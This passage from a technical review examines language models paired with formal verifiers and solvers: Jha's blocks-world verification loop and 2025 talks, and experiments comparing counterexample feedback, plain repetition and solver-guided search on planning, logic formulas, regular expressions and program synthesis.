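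This matters more as proofs become easier to build. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from building proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument is consistent with the measurements of translation accuracy. They also consider AI-written formal models very effective for finding bugs, which they distinguish from proving code correct. An imperfect model is less of a problem when finding bugs, because a developer can confirm each suspected bug in the original code, whereas a certificate of correctness can't be confirmed that way.

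### Jha's position in 2025

In the 2023 loop, the solver checks every plan, and the language model cannot skip the check. Jha's slides for a 2025 talk, *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, instead place large models at the top of the system, with "dedicated reasoning engines available as a tool", citing longer prompts and better reasoning. This makes the system more flexible, but if the model decides when to call a solver, the guarantee covers only the parts the model submits. Requiring every plan to be checked before it leaves the system would restore the 2023 guarantee.

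Jha also proposes checking whether different models' conclusions agree. In one example from the slides, a person in military gear is ready to take a "shot", which could mean a photograph or a bullet. One model assigns only 30% confidence to the object in the person's hands being a gun, while another labels the person a threat. There is no formula for "threat" that a solver could check, so the system has to detect that a word has different meanings across the models or that one model's conclusion fails to account for another's low confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence than a proof, since models with similar training can make the same mistake.

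Jha's summer-school lecture the same year, *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, goes further and uses a large model as the specification for a smaller one. In the example, the smaller model is an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, and the larger one is CLIP, which relates images to text and has about 500 million parameters. CLIP supplies concepts such as "metallic" and "tail", which can be used to check whether the classifier has learned that a car is probably metallic and that something with a tail is probably not a car. This provides a specification where nobody could write a complete definition of a car. It also makes CLIP's errors part of the specification, much as GPT-4's errors became part of the rules for Z3.

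Where no formal rule exists, Jha relies on estimates of uncertainty. Each layer of the system should output a probability distribution over decisions, so that the distance between two layers' distributions measures how much they disagree. A related method combines several tests of whether an input resembles the training data and raises an alarm if any test fails. It guarantees a limit on false alarms for familiar inputs, but how often it catches unfamiliar ones has only been measured in experiments.

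Formal rules remain in the lecture as monitors for systems in operation. If a car is within 25 metres and the vehicle is travelling faster than 25 mph, it must brake in the next time step. In temporal logic this is

G((car within 25 m ∧ speed > 25 mph) → X(acceleration < 0))

where G means "always" and X means "in the next step". A program can check this formula exactly, but a vision-language model has to determine from camera images where the other cars are. In Jha's experiments, off-the-shelf models had limited ability to identify such spatial relations, and fine-tuning improved them significantly. If the model overlooks the car, the condition is false and the monitor reports no violation, whether or not the vehicle brakes.

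## What the tests showed, and whether the counterexamples did the work

Jha and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 20 random blocks-world problems with three blocks each. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and, from largest to smallest, the older Davinci, Curie, Babbage and Ada. They then tested the two best models on larger problems, with 20 of each size. These are the only figures for the method from 2023 apart from the June paper's experiments, which Jha and colleagues call preliminary in an abstract that gives no numbers.

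### The 2023 scores

The charts in the September paper give these numbers of problems solved, out of 20. A dash means that there is no reported score.

| Model | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 4 | 6 | 1 | – |
| Davinci | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Curie | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Babbage | 2 | – | – | – | – |
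| Ada | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Twenty problems leave wide margins of error. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20, and 3% to 30% for 2 out of 20. GPT-4 was therefore clearly worse with ten blocks than with three. Its scores of 11, 11 and 9 on the sizes in between are too close to show a trend, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 4 to 6 is probably due to chance.

An ordinary search program quickly solves problems of up to six blocks, so the scores are mainly useful as evidence about the loop.

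Jha and colleagues chart the loop's results for three, four, five and six blocks, but not for ten. Each of the four charts shows how many trials GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo took on each of the 20 problems, on an axis from 0 to 10. In the text, Jha and colleagues say only that the models take "a few iterations" to reach a correct plan, and they do not explain how the charts treat a problem that the loop never solved.

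It is also unclear whether the totals in the table are for the models alone or with the loop. The order of the text suggests the models alone, because the totals come before the trial charts, which are presented as a study of "how LLMs are improved by adding verification in the loop". In that case the table is a baseline, and the paper gives no total for the method it proposes. If the totals include the loop, GPT-4 failed on 11 of the 20 six-block problems and 18 of the 20 ten-block problems despite the feedback.

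### What asking again could achieve

On either reading, there is no comparison with the simplest alternative, which is to discard a failed plan and send the original prompt again. The verifier would still recognise a correct plan when one appeared, but the model would never see a counterexample. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

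1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If the totals are for single unaided tries, ten tries would raise GPT-4's success rate from 45% to 99.7% on six blocks and from 10% to 65% on ten blocks. If the totals are instead for a loop of up to ten tries, a success rate of only 5.8% per try would be enough to produce 9 out of 20 on six blocks, and about 1% would produce 2 out of 20 on ten blocks. One would therefore expect charts in which GPT-4 succeeds after several trials even if the model learned nothing from the feedback.

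These figures are the most that repeated tries could achieve, because they assume that all problems of one size are equally hard. If GPT-4 solves half of the six-block problems 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 45%, but ten tries would solve only 83% of the problems. If it always solves nine problems and never the other eleven, more tries add nothing. They also add nothing if the model always gives its most probable answer, since the same prompt then produces the same plan.

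In tests on other tasks, repeating a prompt succeeded much less often than the formula predicts. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, gave models several small worlds of objects with properties and relations. Some objects were labelled, and the model had to write one logical formula that picked out exactly those objects in every world. In one condition, the models received the original prompt up to six times. The table covers 64 difficult problems. Its column for independent tries shows the success rate that the formula above predicts for six tries, based on the success rate of the first answer.

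| Model | First answer | Six independent tries (calculated) | Up to six tries (measured) | With feedback and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8% | 99% | 78.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5% | 94% | 56.2% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 68% | 37.5% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9% | 50% | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4% | 45% | 25.0% | 34.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 7.8% | 39% | 18.8% | 34.4% |

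Repetition helped every model, but much less than it would have if the tries had been independent and the problems equally hard.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong has the same limit. In *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to write short programs that meet logical specifications. After a wrong answer, they told it to try something different, without saying what was wrong. The model solved 49.8% of 609 problems within six tries. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 11%, and the sixth try would have solved another 6% of the problems. It added less than 2%, and none in integer arithmetic, so Li and colleagues stopped at six tries.

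### Feedback compared with repetition

The last column of the table shows the results when Batzoglou replaced plain repetition with a fuller loop. Each later prompt contained the original problem, the model's first formula, the best formula so far and the objects that this formula still got wrong. The loop did better than repetition in all nine comparisons, six on the difficult problems and three on a broader set of 300, by between 6.2 and 25.0 percentage points. In seven, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The loop also made fewer calls to the model in every comparison.

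Simply asking the model again still accounts for a good part of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 57.8% to 89.1% with the full loop, a gain of 31.3 points, and 20.3 of those points came from repetition alone. Across the six models in the table, repetition alone produced between 41% and 65% of the gain. An experiment that compares only the first answer with the loop's final result could therefore make the counterexamples' contribution look roughly twice as large as it is.

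The remainder cannot be credited to the counterexamples alone either, because a program also edits the formulas between calls. If a formula φ matches too many objects, the program looks for a condition r that excludes the wrong ones and forms φ ∧ r ("φ and r"). If φ misses some objects, it looks for a condition e that covers them and forms φ ∨ e ("φ or e"). In the seven configurations with complete records, these edits reduced the number of errors in 83% to 98% of the invalid formulas, although they rarely removed every error at once. Batzoglou did not test the feedback without the edits, so the experiment supports the combination but does not show how much the feedback contributed.

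The loop also improved the formulas' fit to the given worlds more than it improved the underlying rule. On worlds the models had not seen, GPT-5.6 Sol's formulas were completely correct for 32.8% of the problems with the loop and 29.7% with repetition. For Grok 4.5, the loop did worse than repetition, at 18.8% against 25.0%. A formula can pass the check by treating each given world as a special case, which a blocks-world plan cannot do if the solver's rules are right.

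The study of regular expressions by Liu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the counterexamples. In its control condition, the model received randomly chosen strings, each labelled as matching the hidden pattern or not. The number of strings grew from 3 to as many as 3,000. In the other conditions, the model started with at most 8 strings and then received up to 250 counterexamples per round for up to 12 rounds. The maximum number of strings was therefore about the same, and the main difference was whether they came from the model's own errors.

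The effect depended on difficulty, which Liu and colleagues measured by how deeply a pattern nests repetitions inside one another. With no repetition, every method always succeeded. With four levels, 3.2% of runs succeeded using random strings and 23.8% using counterexamples. Adding the reflection and repair steps raised the counterexample success rate to 38.1%. For most patterns that involved repetition, using counterexamples alone also took fewer tokens than using random strings.

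In one variant, the model proposed ten patterns at a time and the system kept the one that fitted the examples best. This did no better than a single proposal with counterexamples. It scored 61.9% against 71.4% on patterns with two levels of nesting, and both scored 61.9% on patterns with three. However, the ten candidates came from one response and probably resembled one another, so the result is weaker evidence against ten separate tries.

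### Why feedback helps more in some tasks

In the regular-expression task, the target pattern is hidden, so a counterexample gives the model information it could not otherwise have. It also exposes errors far more efficiently than a random string. If a candidate is wrong on one string in a thousand, a random string has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the error, while a counterexample always does.

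A blocks-world prompt, by contrast, already contains enough information to determine that "pick-up b2" is illegal. Feedback can still help by identifying a mistake the model made, but it adds no new facts. The large gains in learning regular expressions therefore do not show that counterexamples would help as much in planning.

Batzoglou's task is a better match, since the prompt includes every labelled object and the model could check its own formula. The calendar problems of Gundawar and colleagues are also a better match, and there feedback that named specific errors helped more than feedback that only rejected the answer. Both support the view that a model can use feedback about facts it already has.

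In some reasoning tasks, however, a loop with a reliable verifier keeps most or all of its gains even when the prompt omits past guesses. The model cannot learn from its errors then, so the benefit has to come from the verifier recognising a correct answer when the model produces one. Both this explanation and the one Jha and colleagues prefer fit the published 2023 results for the blocks world.

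An experiment to separate them would give the same model the same problems and the same number of tries under three conditions: repeating the original prompt, rejecting the answer without details, and returning an invalid prefix. It would also need more than 20 problems. If each condition used different problems, it would take about 100 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 65%. Using the same problems in every condition would usually reduce that number.

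### Using wrong answers to guide a solver

Jha and colleagues return a wrong plan to the model as a warning. Li and colleagues instead pass the wrong answers to a conventional program that searches for solutions. They criticise the 2023 design for relying on the language model alone to propose solutions, which gives up the strengths of systematic search.

Their method assumes that a wrong answer often resembles the right one. It starts with a grammar, a list of rules for building programs, and gives every rule a weight of 1. A rule's weight goes up each time one of the model's wrong answers uses it, and the weights are then converted to probabilities. In an example from Polgreen's talk *Making The Most Out Of Large Language Models For Program Synthesis*, the comparison "≥" occurs three times in the model's guesses, which raises its weight to 4. The weights of the rules that build conditions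 total 10, so "≥" gets a probability of 40% in the search, while a rule that never occurred gets 10%. The search program is the learner in an otherwise ordinary CEGIS loop.

The results on the 609 problems were:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, up to six tries | 49.8% |
| Search with equal weights | 50.7% |
| Search with weights from GPT-3.5's answers | 52.9% |
| Search that consults GPT-3.5 as it runs | 67.0% |
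| cvc5, a leading conventional solver | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 first, then weighted search on what it failed to solve | 80.1% |

It is unclear how much of the 80.1% is a result of the guidance. Weights from the model's answers raised the search's score from 50.7% to only 52.9%, although the weighted search solved a noticeably different set of problems. Much of the gain may come from running two methods that fail on different problems. Li and colleagues do not report results for GPT-3.5 followed by a search with equal weights, which would show how much the wrong answers contributed. With a simpler search algorithm, the guidance raised the score more, from 31.0% to 40.3%.

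The version that consults the model during the search is better evidence for exchanging information. It shows GPT-3.5 a partial program and asks for helper functions that could complete it. If this fails, later prompts add the latest wrong candidate and the counterexample that refuted it. This version beat the equally weighted search by 16 percentage points, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the counterexamples from that of the helper functions.

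Models and solvers complement each other because they tend to fail on different problems. Problems that only GPT-3.5 solved had solutions 4.7 times as long, on average, as those that only cvc5 solved. A solver searches short programs quickly, but the number of candidates grows rapidly as programs get longer. A model can write a long program in one go but may get a small detail wrong.

The results also depend on the form of the specification. Polgreen cites work on translating existing programs, where the specification is itself a program. In that work, language models solved 99% of the problems and conventional search solved 94%. GPT-3.5 did worse on logical constraints, possibly because they are rarer in training data than ordinary code.

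Batzoglou found a similar division of labour with much newer models. A Z3-based program designed for the task solved 59.7% of the 300 problems without a language model. Across both problem sets and two such programs, running Z3 first and using the language-model loop only on the problems Z3 failed to solve raised the final success rate by 2.2 to 11.5 percentage points. It also cut calls to the model by 8.3% to 46.6%.

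The same idea would suit the printed blocks-world example, where a planning program could keep the failed plan's four legal steps and search for the rest. The language model would then only need to produce a useful beginning, and a repeated mistake would no longer stop the process.

### Stronger models

Jha and colleagues argue that language models store knowledge imperfectly, so "simply scaling data and models is not sufficient" to stop them from making things up. Their scores do not test this claim. Davinci, Curie and Babbage scored the same despite differing in size, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them on three blocks.

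The regular-expression results include a related comparison, in which the model stays the same and only the amount of reasoning before each answer changes. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at a medium and at the highest setting on 21 patterns per level of nesting, with one run each:

| GPT-5.4 setting and examples | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning, random strings | 38.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
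| Medium reasoning, full counterexample loop | 90.5% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Highest reasoning, random strings | 90.5% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Highest reasoning, full counterexample loop | 100.0% | 95.2% | 85.7% |

More reasoning with random strings did as well as the full loop at the medium setting on the easiest of these patterns, and better on the other two groups. The 2023 argument did not cover this kind of improvement, since it requires neither more training data nor a larger model. More reasoning leaves fewer errors for a loop to correct, which weakens the case for using counterexamples to remedy poor reasoning.

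Even at the highest setting, counterexamples added between 10 and 24 percentage points, so the loop was not redundant. The stronger learner also used the counterexamples better. On patterns with four levels of nesting, the full loop succeeded 85.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b, the smaller open model in the main experiments.
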